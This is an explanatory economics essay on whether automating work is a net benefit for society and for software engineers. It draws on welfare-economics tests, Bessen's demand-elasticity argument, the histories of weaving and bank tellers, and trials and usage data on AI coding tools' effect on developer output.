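# Is automating work a net benefit? Productivity gains and job displacement among software engineers and similar specialists

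## What does it mean for automation to be a net benefit?

Automation happens when a machine or a program does a task that a person did before. A task is a unit of work, such as writing a test for a piece of code or translating a page, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Economists separate automation from augmentation, in which a tool makes a person faster or better at a task the person still does. Both often occur in the same job. For example, a software developer may leave the tests to a program and use a tool to speed up the design work. Automation and augmentation both raise productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. Displacement is the loss of work that automation causes, including jobs that employers stop offering to newcomers. Augmentation can also shrink a team, because when ten people each get 25% faster, eight of them can produce what ten did.

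Automation is a net benefit if its gains outweigh its losses. Different people usually get the gains and the losses, so judging this requires a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and economists use more than one. They have also disagreed for two centuries about how much machines harm workers. By 1821, David Ricardo had changed his mind and concluded that machinery could do workers lasting harm, while most of his successors held that displaced workers would find other jobs once markets adjusted. AI systems that write code have now extended this debate to software engineers.

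### Ten specialists and one program

Suppose a firm employs ten specialists at $80,000 a year each. It buys a program for $100,000 a year that does all their work equally well, and dismisses them. After a year without work, all ten find jobs that pay $60,000 a year.

The firm used to spend $800,000 a year on this work and now spends $100,000, so it saves $700,000 a year. It can keep the saving as profit or pass it to customers through lower prices. The ten specialists together lose $800,000 in the first year and $200,000 a year after that, because each then earns $20,000 less than before.

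| | Year one | Each year from year two |
|---|---|---|
| The firm or its customers | +$700,000 | +$700,000 |
| The ten specialists | −$800,000 | −$200,000 |
| Society | −$100,000 | +$500,000 |

The bottom row can also be calculated by comparing what society spends on the program with what the ten workers go on to produce. The firm's output is the same as before, but society now spends $100,000 a year on the program, and ten people are free to do something else. In year one they do no paid work, so the $100,000 buys no extra output. From year two they do work worth $600,000, if their wages are a fair measure of its value, and subtracting the $100,000 gives the $500,000 in the table. The whole social gain therefore comes from the ten people's new work. If none of them ever worked again, society would be $100,000 poorer every year, even though the firm would still save $700,000 a year and have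 excellent productivity figures.

The accounts assume that the program's full price is a real cost. If its maker can supply it for $30,000, the other $70,000 is profit and should be counted as a gain to the maker. They also assume that the ten find work without displacing anyone else or lowering pay in their new field.

The sum leaves out several things. Benefits such as health insurance and pension contributions would make both sides bigger, but they affect the total less than one might expect because the firm saves what the workers lose. Time off has some value, so a year without work is not a full $80,000 loss for everybody, though few people would choose to take time off that way. Some of the ten may have loved the work, and wages don't measure that loss. Individual losses also depend heavily on age. On these figures, a 30-year-old specialist with 35 working years ahead loses $760,000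 over a career, before any discounting. A 60-year-old with five years left loses $160,000 if she finds the $60,000 job, and $400,000 if nobody hires her.

### Whether there is other work to go to

So whether the total is positive depends on whether displaced workers find other jobs. The amount of work in an economy is not fixed. Economists call the common belief that it is, and that machines therefore take work from people for good, the lump of labour fallacy. If the firm cuts its prices, its customers have $700,000 a year to spend on other things, and that spending pays wages elsewhere. Food production employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, but the country did not have mass unemployment at the end of the century. Workers had found jobs in new or previously small industries, including the one that made the farm machines.

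That history is good evidence about the number of jobs, but much weaker evidence about what happens to particular people. The workers of 2000 were different people from the workers of 1900, so those percentages can include a farmhand who lost his job in 1925 and an electronics job that opened in 1955 without anyone having moved from one to the other. New jobs may come later, in another city, for people with other skills, or at lower pay, and many laid-off workers earn less for years. A person can completely reject the idea of a fixed lump of labour and still expect several of the ten specialists never to get back to $80,000.

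The theorists who built the modern case for efficiency knew of this weakness. John Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, considered a policy of closing redundant firms and warned economists not to recommend it until they were "very sure" that the labour and capital it freed would move to where they would produce more.

Workers can lose income to automation even when nobody is dismissed. Suppose the firm lets its ten specialists retire one by one and never refills their posts. Ten graduates who would have taken those jobs at $80,000 go straight into other work at $60,000. Because nobody spends a year unemployed, society is $500,000 a year better off as soon as the switch is complete, and no layoff appears in any statistic. The graduates still lose $200,000 a year between them, and they lose it for longer than dismissed specialists would because they have their whole careers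 ahead of them.

The two losses also differ in how easy they are to observe. A dismissed worker has a former wage, a date of dismissal and often a claim for unemployment benefit. Someone the firm never hired has none of these. Her loss is the difference between the career she gets and the one she would have had, and she may not know about it herself. Counting only layoffs therefore understates the harm automation does to workers.

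### The Pareto and Kaldor–Hicks tests

The strict standard goes back to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The program fails this standard in every year, because ten people earn less than they did before it. Almost every change fails it. Hicks observed that any ordinary policy change moves prices, which always hurts either the buyers or the sellers.

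A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The test came out of a debate over Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept out foreign grain. Repeal made bread cheaper and reduced landowners' income. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call this a gain for the whole community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Lionel Robbins held that economists had no justification for doing so. Nicholas Kaldor answered in 1939 that the comparison was unnecessary, because it was enough that the rest of the community could repay the landlords' entire loss and still be better off. He considered whether anyone should actually repay them a political question on which an economist as such had no standing. Hicks took up the idea the same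 year.

Taken alone, the program's first year fails this test because the winners gain $700,000 and the losers would need $800,000. Over two years, the winners gain $1.4 million and the losers lose $1 million, so the program passes. After that, gains exceed losses by $500,000 every year. The test doesn't require the owner to compensate anyone, but if the owner borrowed $100,000 to get through the first year and paid each specialist $80,000, then $20,000 a year after that, the program would become a Pareto improvement in money terms and the owner would still keep close to $500,000 a year.

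Amartya Sen objected to the Kaldor–Hicks test by asking why a change is an improvement just because the gainers could overcompensate the losers (quoted in DeMartino, 2015, *Harming Irreparably*). If the gainers do pay, the change passes Pareto's test and the Kaldor–Hicks test adds nothing. If they don't, the Kaldor–Hicks test relies on a payment that never happened.

Hicks wrote that, historically, winners have mostly not compensated losers, and that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He wanted economists to consider each reform together with some measure of compensation, and to count any output lost through the compensation itself. But he did not think losers always had a claim, and he thought the claim was weakest for people hurt by inventions, the case at issue here. In a footnote, he called the argument that they should have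 allowed for the risk "probably a decisive consideration" against them. That seems too quick, because although the argument may hold for someone who enters a trade that machines are visibly taking over, it is harder to apply to someone who chose a computing degree in 2015 on nearly everyone's advice.

DeMartino also objects that the test assumes some sum of money could compensate a person for any loss. He lists harms from economic change, including the loss of one's place in a community, the erosion of self-respect and the destruction of a valued way of life, and argues that money cannot compensate for all of them. The winners have $70,000 a year for each of the ten specialists, so from year two the program passes the test unless the average specialist would need more than that each year to feel as well off as before. Probably few people like their work that much. The objection is stronger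 when a whole town or profession disappears.

The Kaldor–Hicks test also has a technical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that it can approve a change and then approve its reversal. Allan Feldman's entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that this can happen when a change gives society more of one good and less of another, relative prices shift, and people have different preferences. The winners from the change may be able to compensate the losers, and after the change, those who would gain from undoing it may be able to compensate those who would lose. One firm's automation program moves prices too little for this to matter much, but an automation wave that made software nearly free and left housing expensive might move them enough. Feldman concludes that theorists should find all such tests disappointing, and that applied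 economists have to hope the price changes are small and make "a leap of faith".

### What a dollar is worth, and to whom

All the figures so far give a dollar the same weight, whoever holds it. Arthur Pigou rejected that assumption, at least in principle, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He argued that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one of similar temperament must raise total satisfaction, because it meets more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. Hicks noticed that Pigou and his teacher Alfred Marshall then forgot this when they added up their totals. Hicks thought that any total needs weights, that equal weights are just one choice among many, and that nothing in economics determines which weights are right.

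People who do choose weights often start with logarithmic utility, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. A 1% raise is then worth the same to anybody, and a dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how fast the value of money falls as income rises, and a higher elasticity gives more weight to the poor. Logarithmic utility has an elasticity of 1.0. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which tells British officials how to weigh present against future benefits, assumes 1.0 but also cites a 2008 estimate of 1.3 and a 2018 estimate of 1.5.

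From year two of the program, the ten specialists earn $60,000 instead of $80,000, a loss of 10 × ln(80,000/60,000), or about 2.9 units. (Year one is left out because their income is zero, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and one would have to guess what they live on.) If the firm passes the whole saving to 7,000 customers who each have an income of $60,000, each saves $100 a year, and the total gain is 7,000 × ln(60,100/60,000), or about 11.7 units. If one owner with an income of $5 million keeps the whole saving instead, the gain is ln(5.7/5.0), or about 0.13 units.

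| From year two | Elasticity 1.0 (logarithmic) | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, $80,000 to $60,000 | −2.9 | −2.7 |
| 7,000 customers, $100 each | +11.7 | +11.7 |
| One owner, $5 million to $5.7 million | +0.13 | +0.014 |

An extra dollar for a person on $60,000 counts the same in both columns. In the first column, the owner's $700,000 does about as much good as $7,900 would do among people on $60,000. The same program, with the same $500,000 surplus, is a clear gain in one version and a clear loss in the other, and raising the elasticity to 1.5 widens the gap.

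Real cases fall between these two. With logarithmic weights, the gains and losses balance when about 24% of the saving, or some $167,000 a year, reaches customers like these as lower prices and the owner keeps the rest. Economists call the share that reaches customers the pass-through. It does not appear in the dollar accounts, but in this example it determines whether automation is a net benefit.

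Hicks objected that the weights are arbitrary. Hendren (2020) offers weights that do not depend on a guess about anyone's satisfaction. Each weight is what it costs the government to get one more dollar to people at a given level of income. Taxes and benefits change how much people work and earn, so the cost is usually not exactly a dollar. If it takes $1.10 of public money to get a dollar to a low earner, then a price cut that gives the low earner a dollar is worth $1.10. This stays close to the original idea because it tests whether the winners could compensate the losers through the existing tax system. The resulting weights may be much less steep than logarithmic ones, and a person who wants to favor the poor more than current tax policy does will find them too flat.

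### The long-run defence

Defenders of the Kaldor–Hicks test mostly concede that a single change can leave people worse off, but they reply that people live through many changes. The ten specialists are also customers, and other firms' programs make other things cheaper for them. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a community keeps choosing the changes that raise productive efficiency, there is "a strong probability that almost all of them would be better off" after enough time. He called this the creed of classical economics and admitted that it required a great deal of patience. Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, makes the argument with historical examples. Blacksmiths lost out to cars and Indian bullock-drivers to trucks, but the growth that came with such changes raised incomes from about $3 a day to $137. She asks whether one would choose to be born into the poorer society or the richer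 one, and allows that the richer one might have a safety net like Norway's.

This argument is very strong when applied to centuries. Most people in rich countries today, including the descendants of the handloom weavers, would be much worse off living in 1800.

Each of the ten specialists lost $20,000 a year. If a typical change saves each customer $100 a year, as the firm's program did, a specialist would need to benefit from 200 such changes to make up her loss. A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in 1972 that gains would even out for each person if losses fell more or less at random and no loss, or run of losses, was large enough to force someone out before later gains could make up for it. The specialists lost a quarter of their income, which is not a small loss. Losses from automation also don't fall at random. A program that can do one specialist's work can usually do the work of others in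 the same trade, and someone who retrains for a related job may find that the next version of the program can do that job too.

Liscow, in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), doubts that gains and losses even out on a larger scale. He separates efficient policies that spread their benefits equally from those that systematically give more to the rich without the rich paying for their larger share. Over a long series of policies of the second kind, the gains to the rich accumulate instead of cancelling out. A later essay, *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, replies that such arguments ignore who funds public projects and draw an arbitrary line between biased and unbiased policies. It holds that treating efficiency and redistribution as a trade-off is still the most useful approach. Its point about funding has some force for a public road, where the rich may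 have paid most of the taxes, but not for a private firm's program, where the burden falls on the ten specialists who lose their jobs.

The long-run argument is also hard to defend if "everyone" is taken literally. Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2009) after a debate in which his opponent had used the argument, called that literal version crazy. He argued that the world had over six billion people, some with very odd preferences and some of those already extremely satisfied, so it was not credible that efficiency would make every one of them better off. Hicks had more carefully said "almost all".

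Even the careful version is not guaranteed to hold, as Xu and Yoshihara (2025) prove in *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?* In their model, each generation works when young and lives on its savings when old, and technology improves from period to period until it settles at a higher level. They look for a rule for sharing out goods that wastes nothing, leaves nobody worse off than they would be on their own, and eventually makes both the young and the old at least as well off as the young and old of the first period. No rule can meet all three conditions in every such economy. Competitive markets meet the first two, so they cannot always meet the third. The problem arises because one starting point can lead to different paths of growth. If only one path were possible, some rule could raise everyone along it.

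Xu and Yoshihara suggest pairing markets with redistribution. The growing economy can afford this, but some people would end up with less than they could have had on their own. The theorem doesn't estimate how many people lose, or how much. It also compares people with their ancestors at the same stage of life. Everyone in the model works for a single period, so it can't represent someone who trains for a job at 22 and loses it at 45.

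## When does making workers more productive create jobs, and when does it remove them?

The ten specialists in the example lost their jobs because the firm wanted as much of their work as before and could get all of it from a program. But firms often want more of something once it gets cheaper. If a tool doubles what each developer can write, a company can halve its team, or keep everyone and build the projects it used to turn down.

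Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks that firms divide between people and machines. Automating a task reduces the demand for labour, which they call the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs, so buyers want more of the product or have money left for other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines don't do. This is the productivity effect. Finally, new tasks that people do better than machines bring labour back into production, which is the reinstatement effect.

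The net effect on jobs depends on how much the machine saves and how fast new tasks arrive. Suppose a task costs $30 when a person does it. A machine that does it for $29 displaces that person just as one that does it for $3 would, but it saves $1 instead of $27. Automation that saves little can therefore be worse for employment than automation that saves a lot. Using estimates from US industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades to 2017 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), slower productivity growth, and weaker creation of new tasks for workers.

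Over longer periods, reinstatement has been large. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. New work also tends to pay well. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) explains that few people yet have the expertise it requires, so those who do earn more. But new work seldom goes to the people whose old work disappeared. Autor and Thompson note, for example, that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers.

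### The elasticity rule

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, James Bessen (2019) derives a formula for the size of the productivity effect for a single product. If A is output per worker, w the wage and L the number of workers, output is A × L. If pay is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to cost, the price is p = w/A, so at a given wage a 50% rise in productivity cuts the price by a third.

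How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If ε is the same at every price, the quantity is proportional to p^(−ε). With a constant wage, that makes it proportional to A^ε. Dividing the quantity by output per worker gives the number of workers needed:

L is proportional to A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

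Higher productivity creates jobs in an industry if the elasticity of demand, ε, is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1. If productivity rises 50%, employment grows by about 22% with an elasticity of 1.5 (1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22) and falls by about 18% with an elasticity of 0.5 (1.5^(−0.5) ≈ 0.82). Bessen points out that when demand is elastic, faster technical change means faster job growth, contrary to what most people expect.

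The formula applies only if people keep doing part of the work. If a machine does all of it, extra demand for the product creates no demand for workers. Bessen found that full automation of an occupation had been very rare: of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operators had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. The formula would not apply to AI that could do a developer's whole job.

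Pay is also seldom the only cost. A software company spends money on servers, offices, sales and support as well as on developers. Suppose developers' pay is a share s of the cost of each unit, and the firm uses its inputs in fixed proportions. A 1% rise in developers' productivity then lowers the cost by only s percent, and the quantity sold rises by ε × s percent. Since the firm needs 1% fewer developers per unit, their number grows only if ε × s is greater than 1, so the elasticity of demand, ε, must be above 1/s. If developers' pay is half the cost, the elasticity must be above 2, and if it is a fifth, above 5. The required elasticity rises as productivity improves, because developers' pay becomes a smaller share of the cost.

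If pass-through is incomplete, the elasticity must be higher still, above 1/(θ × s), where θ is the pass-through. The table shows what a 50% rise in developers' productivity does in four cases.

| Case | Price | Quantity sold | Developer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay is the whole cost, elasticity 1.5 | −33% | +84% | +22% |
| Pay is the whole cost, elasticity 0.5 | −33% | +22% | −18% |
| Pay is half the cost, elasticity 1.5 | −17% | +31% | −12% |
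| Pay is half the cost, half the saving reaches buyers, elasticity 1.5 | −8% | +14% | −24% |

With the same tool and the same elasticity of 1.5, the number of developers can thus rise by a fifth or fall by a quarter. In the third case, the firm employs fewer developers, but if the other half of the cost is pay for salespeople and support staff on similar wages, their number grows by 31% and the firm's total headcount by almost 10%.

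The 1/s rule relies on the strict assumption that companies use developers and other inputs in fixed proportions. A company that can use cheaper developer time in place of other inputs, for instance by building a tool it used to rent, will hire more developers than the rule predicts. A company can also use the time it saves to improve its product at the same price, which attracts buyers much as a lower price does. If developers are scarce, though, extra demand raises their pay, so prices fall less and employment grows less.

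### How demand for cloth filled up

The elasticity of demand for a product can change over time. Bessen (2015) recounts in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the 19th century, yet the number of factory weavers rose. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over that century and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as much labour at the end as at the start. By the middle of the 20th century, cheaper cloth no longer attracted many extra buyers, and employment fell. The cotton and synthetic weaving industry had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

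Bessen's explanation is that people have many possible uses for cloth and buy it for each use they value above its price. A first set of clothes is worth a high price, but curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. A price cut therefore adds many uses when cloth is expensive and few when it is already very cheap, because most uses are already met. If the values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the elasticity of demand drops below 1 once the price falls under half the maximum, so industry employment peaks when half of all possible uses are met. Bessen shows that several other common distributions also have a turning point.

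He fitted a model of this kind to two centuries of data and estimated the elasticity at each end of the period.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these very rough estimates. The model leaves out close substitutes, and it overpredicts employment in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports took more of the market. But the reversal is hard to dispute, since in all three industries jobs grew alongside productivity for decades and then shrank while productivity kept rising.

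Faster progress can mean more jobs, but it also moves an industry down its demand curve sooner, towards the point where people have most of what they want. In 2019 Bessen limited his optimism about AI to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets might be saturated after that.

### Software output per developer

Software developers have been getting more productive for a long time, so their history offers evidence about the elasticity. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 2025. Employment grew too, reaching a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Bessen attributes the job growth to real software output growing by about 9.3% a year, much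 faster than productivity.

He gives no dates for the 9.3%, but it fits much better as an average for 2003–2025 than for 2022–2025. Output per developer grew by 6.0% a year in 2022–2025, so a 9.3% rate would mean that the number of developers grew by about 3% a year, or some 10% by early 2026. But adding 400,000 people to reach 2.5 million is a rise of 19%. Over 2003–2025, output per developer grew by about 4.2% a year, which would mean that the number of developers grew by about 4.9% a year.

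Productivity and employment in software rose together for two decades. It is much less clear whether the productivity growth caused the job growth, because people also wanted more software for reasons largely unrelated to developers' productivity. Smartphones arrived, computing got cheaper, and businesses moved their sales online. If the elasticity of demand was only 0.5, productivity growth would have added about 2% a year to output, and the other causes about 7%. The number of developers would still have grown by 4.9% a year, as it did, but each gain in productivity would have left fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been.

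The two possibilities lead to opposite forecasts. If AI tools raise productivity by 20% a year while other sources of demand keep growing at their old pace, the number of developers would grow by about 13% a year with an elasticity of 1.5 and shrink by about 2% a year with an elasticity of 0.5. Bessen writes that output per developer has risen 150% since 2003 and that it is hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" would not also increase jobs. But the 150% rise took 22 years, during which other sources of demand had time to grow. If the 50% rise takes only two or three years, whether jobs increase will depend almost entirely on the elasticity.

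The output series also has weaknesses. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending on software by a price index, which requires them to judge how much better this year's software is than last year's. Software that a company writes for its own use has no price, so statisticians generally value it by what it cost to make. A team that writes twice as much for the same pay may then appear to have produced no more than before. The series divides all of this output by the number of software developers, although other people help to make software, including computer programmers, who mainly write code to a specification and are counted separately in US statistics. Bessen notes that the programmer title has been in decline for decades. When an employer changes a programmer's title to developer, the count of developers rises although nobody has been hired. Bessen calls the figures since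 2022 "only suggestive" because they cover such a short period.

One early sign suggests that demand for software may respond less than Bessen expects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied the effects of AI coding tools and found a moderate increase in new apps across four major app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. This is roughly what one would expect if the market were starting to fill up, though consumer apps compete for people's limited time, so the result may not carry over to software that businesses buy. Bessen argues that technology also creates products nobody had thought to ask for, and that for the near future people will be needed to design them and check that they work.

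### Which tasks disappear

Employment and pay can move in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to the elasticity rule. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) observe that most jobs combine expert tasks, which take training, with simple ones that nearly anybody could do. A worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated. If automation removes the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, fewer people qualify for it, and pay goes up. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment grows and pay goes down.

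Their main example is two office jobs that computers changed at about the same time. Accounting clerks used to record transactions, do arithmetic and file papers. Software took over most of that and left them to reconcile accounts and solve problems. Inventory clerks used to track stock and calculate prices, which took some training. Scanners and inventory systems took over those tasks and left mostly counting and shelving.

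| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

Proofreaders, like accounting clerks, became fewer and better paid. They used to compare a manuscript with a galley proof, the printer's trial copy, and mark the typesetter's errors. Digital proofs made that unnecessary, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes today's proofreaders as closer to copy editors, who work with authors on grammar and structure. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), an account of a talk by Autor, reports that taxi driver employment rose 249% between 2000 and 2020 while wages stagnated, because drivers no longer needed to know the best routes by heart.

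Autor and Thompson tested the idea on changes in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new, and measured the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's expertise requirements was associated with an 18% rise in wages and, as they had predicted, a fall in employment.

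The clerks' figures have other possible explanations. Businesses may have needed only so much bookkeeping (inelastic demand), so better software let them meet that need with fewer accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this as a plausible alternative, but their model excludes it by assuming that demand is elastic. Online shopping created a great many warehouse jobs, which must explain part of the rise in inventory clerks. The 39% rise in average pay compares everyone who held the job in 1980 with everyone who held it in 2018, so it doesn't show that individual clerks got raises. If the lowest-paid clerks lost their jobs, the average would go up without anyone earning more.

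For software engineers, the effect depends on seniority. Autor and Thompson argue that code generators such as GitHub Copilot relieve senior engineers of simple tasks, such as writing standard code, looking up syntax and routine debugging. Senior engineers can then spend more time on design, and their pay should rise. For junior engineers, writing basic working code was the expert task. Automating it should lower entry-level pay, but it may raise employment by opening the field to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill.

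The argument is convincing about which tasks will be automated, but its hopeful conclusion about juniors depends on employers wanting to hire them. A company could instead have a senior engineer supervise a tool that writes the basic code, and hire no juniors. Autor and Thompson recognize that this would cause trouble later, because firms can't all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else. They suggest that apprenticeships or something like medical residencies could fill the gap. Their division between junior and senior work also changes with the technology. Coding agents, which write, run and change code over many steps, can do some of the problem-solving that the argument leaves to senior engineers. As agents improve, they will automate the expert part of more senior engineers' work.

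### Bank tellers after 2010

The best-known example of automation that did not destroy jobs is the automated teller machine (ATM), which Bessen described in 2015. American banks rapidly increased their use of ATMs from the mid-1990s, and the average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also took on new work, such as selling loans and other services to customers they knew. Fortune (2026) describes the number of teller jobs as broadly stable from 1980 through 2010.

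Even in those years, new branches replaced most but not all of the teller jobs lost in the cities. Tellers per branch fell by 35% while the number of branches rose by 43%, which leaves about 7% fewer tellers. David Autor, quoted in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), says a wave of deregulation also encouraged the new branches. It is unknown how many would have opened without it, but as with software, some of the growth in demand had causes other than the technology.

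Teller jobs declined sharply after 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2012), in *Tellers*, counted 560,000 tellers in 2010 and expected 567,300 by 2020. The 2026 edition gives 339,200 for 2025, 39% fewer than in 2010, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. Oks, using a FRED series that counts only full-time tellers, gives 332,000 in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Politicians still repeat the older account. Oks quotes Vice President JD Vance saying that the country has more bank tellers today than when the ATM was created.

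Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in bank teller jobs. ATMs took over some of a teller's tasks, but branches still needed people for the rest. Mobile banking gave customers a reason not to visit the branch. The timing supports him. According to the Richmond Fed (2025), the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also blames online banking. Saturation probably contributed too, since the bureau warned in 2012 that certain areas already had an abundance of banks.

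Even with perfect data on ATMs, branches and tellers up to 2004, a careful economist would have concluded that demand was responsive enough to protect tellers' jobs, but the number of tellers began to decline around 2010. Someone who became a teller at 22 in 1980 could work for thirty years before the decline, while someone who started at the same age in 2005 had only five. For software developers, the counterpart of mobile banking would be customers asking an AI system directly for the result they want instead of using an application built by a developer.

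## How much more software do developers produce with AI?

Bessen estimates that output per developer has grown 6% a year since 2022, but this figure combines the effect of AI with everything else that changed in the industry. To isolate that effect, researchers have compared developers who use AI tools with similar developers who don't, or the same people's work with and without the tools. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to almost three times the output. Much of the variation comes from how new the tools were and what the researchers counted as output.

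### The early trials

GitHub Copilot, which went on general release in June 2022, was the first AI coding tool that large numbers of developers used. It was an autocomplete that suggested the next lines as a developer typed. Peng and colleagues (2023) tested it in near-laboratory conditions, and experiments of that kind generally found gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, then measured its effect in ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave access to randomly chosen developers out of 4,867. Each week, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before they join the project.

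The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, recent hires and junior staff gained the most, and Cui and colleagues found no statistically significant gain for senior staff. Between 30% and 40% of the engineers never tried Copilot. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has reported on two of its own trials. The earlier one ran from February to June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet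 models.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points, so on average they believed the tools had made them faster. This result is compatible with the company trials, since people who know a codebase that well may have had less to gain, like the senior staff at Microsoft.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier one, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten returning developers now took 18% less time, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Between 30%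 and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

The missing tasks are therefore the ones on which AI would have saved the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task took. By early 2026, it was getting hard to find developers willing to work without AI, as a randomised trial requires.

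### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's guesses about their own work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more value they produced, respondents gave a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

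The gap arises because developers choose different work when AI makes tasks faster. Suppose a developer used to spend a day building one feature. With AI, she builds the feature and a dashboard for her data in one day, which would have taken her three days without AI. But she would not have built the dashboard without AI, and if it is worth a quarter as much as the feature, she now produces 1.25 times the value. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes the same point about its estimates of how long engineers would need to write AI-assisted code by hand. The time saved is an upper bound, because without AI they would build less or build something else. Measures of speed can also understate the gain when AI lets developers do valuable work they could not do before.

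Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they know how wrong developers were in the 2025 trial, or perhaps because they give that result too much weight.

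### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues tracked the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and combined it with Microsoft's internal records of who used Copilot, so they didn't need volunteers or self-reports. GitHub is the main site for storing and sharing code. Developers there save a set of related changes as a commit, submit commits for review in a pull request, and publish a new version of a project as a release.

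They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete arrived in 2022. Interactive agents, which write and run code while the developer watches, spread from early 2025. Autonomous agents, which carry out a whole task unattended and submit a pull request, followed in May 2025. The tools leave traces that show when a developer started using them. For example, Anthropic's agent Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so the date a developer first saved such a file is roughly when she adopted it.

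Demirer, Musolff and Yang paired each AI adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Non-users from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were probably using AI in ways the researchers couldn't see, and those who really avoided it in 2025 may have been less active developers to begin with. They then measured each developer's weekly output relative to that developer's average for the 11 weeks before adoption, and compared the two members of each pair.

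In weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting, autocomplete raised commits by 36%, interactive agents by 109% and autonomous agents by 34%. Added together, these give cumulative gains of roughly 40%, 140% and 180%. The developer data end in December 2025. Later tools may well do more, since the gain among the earliest users of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in late November.

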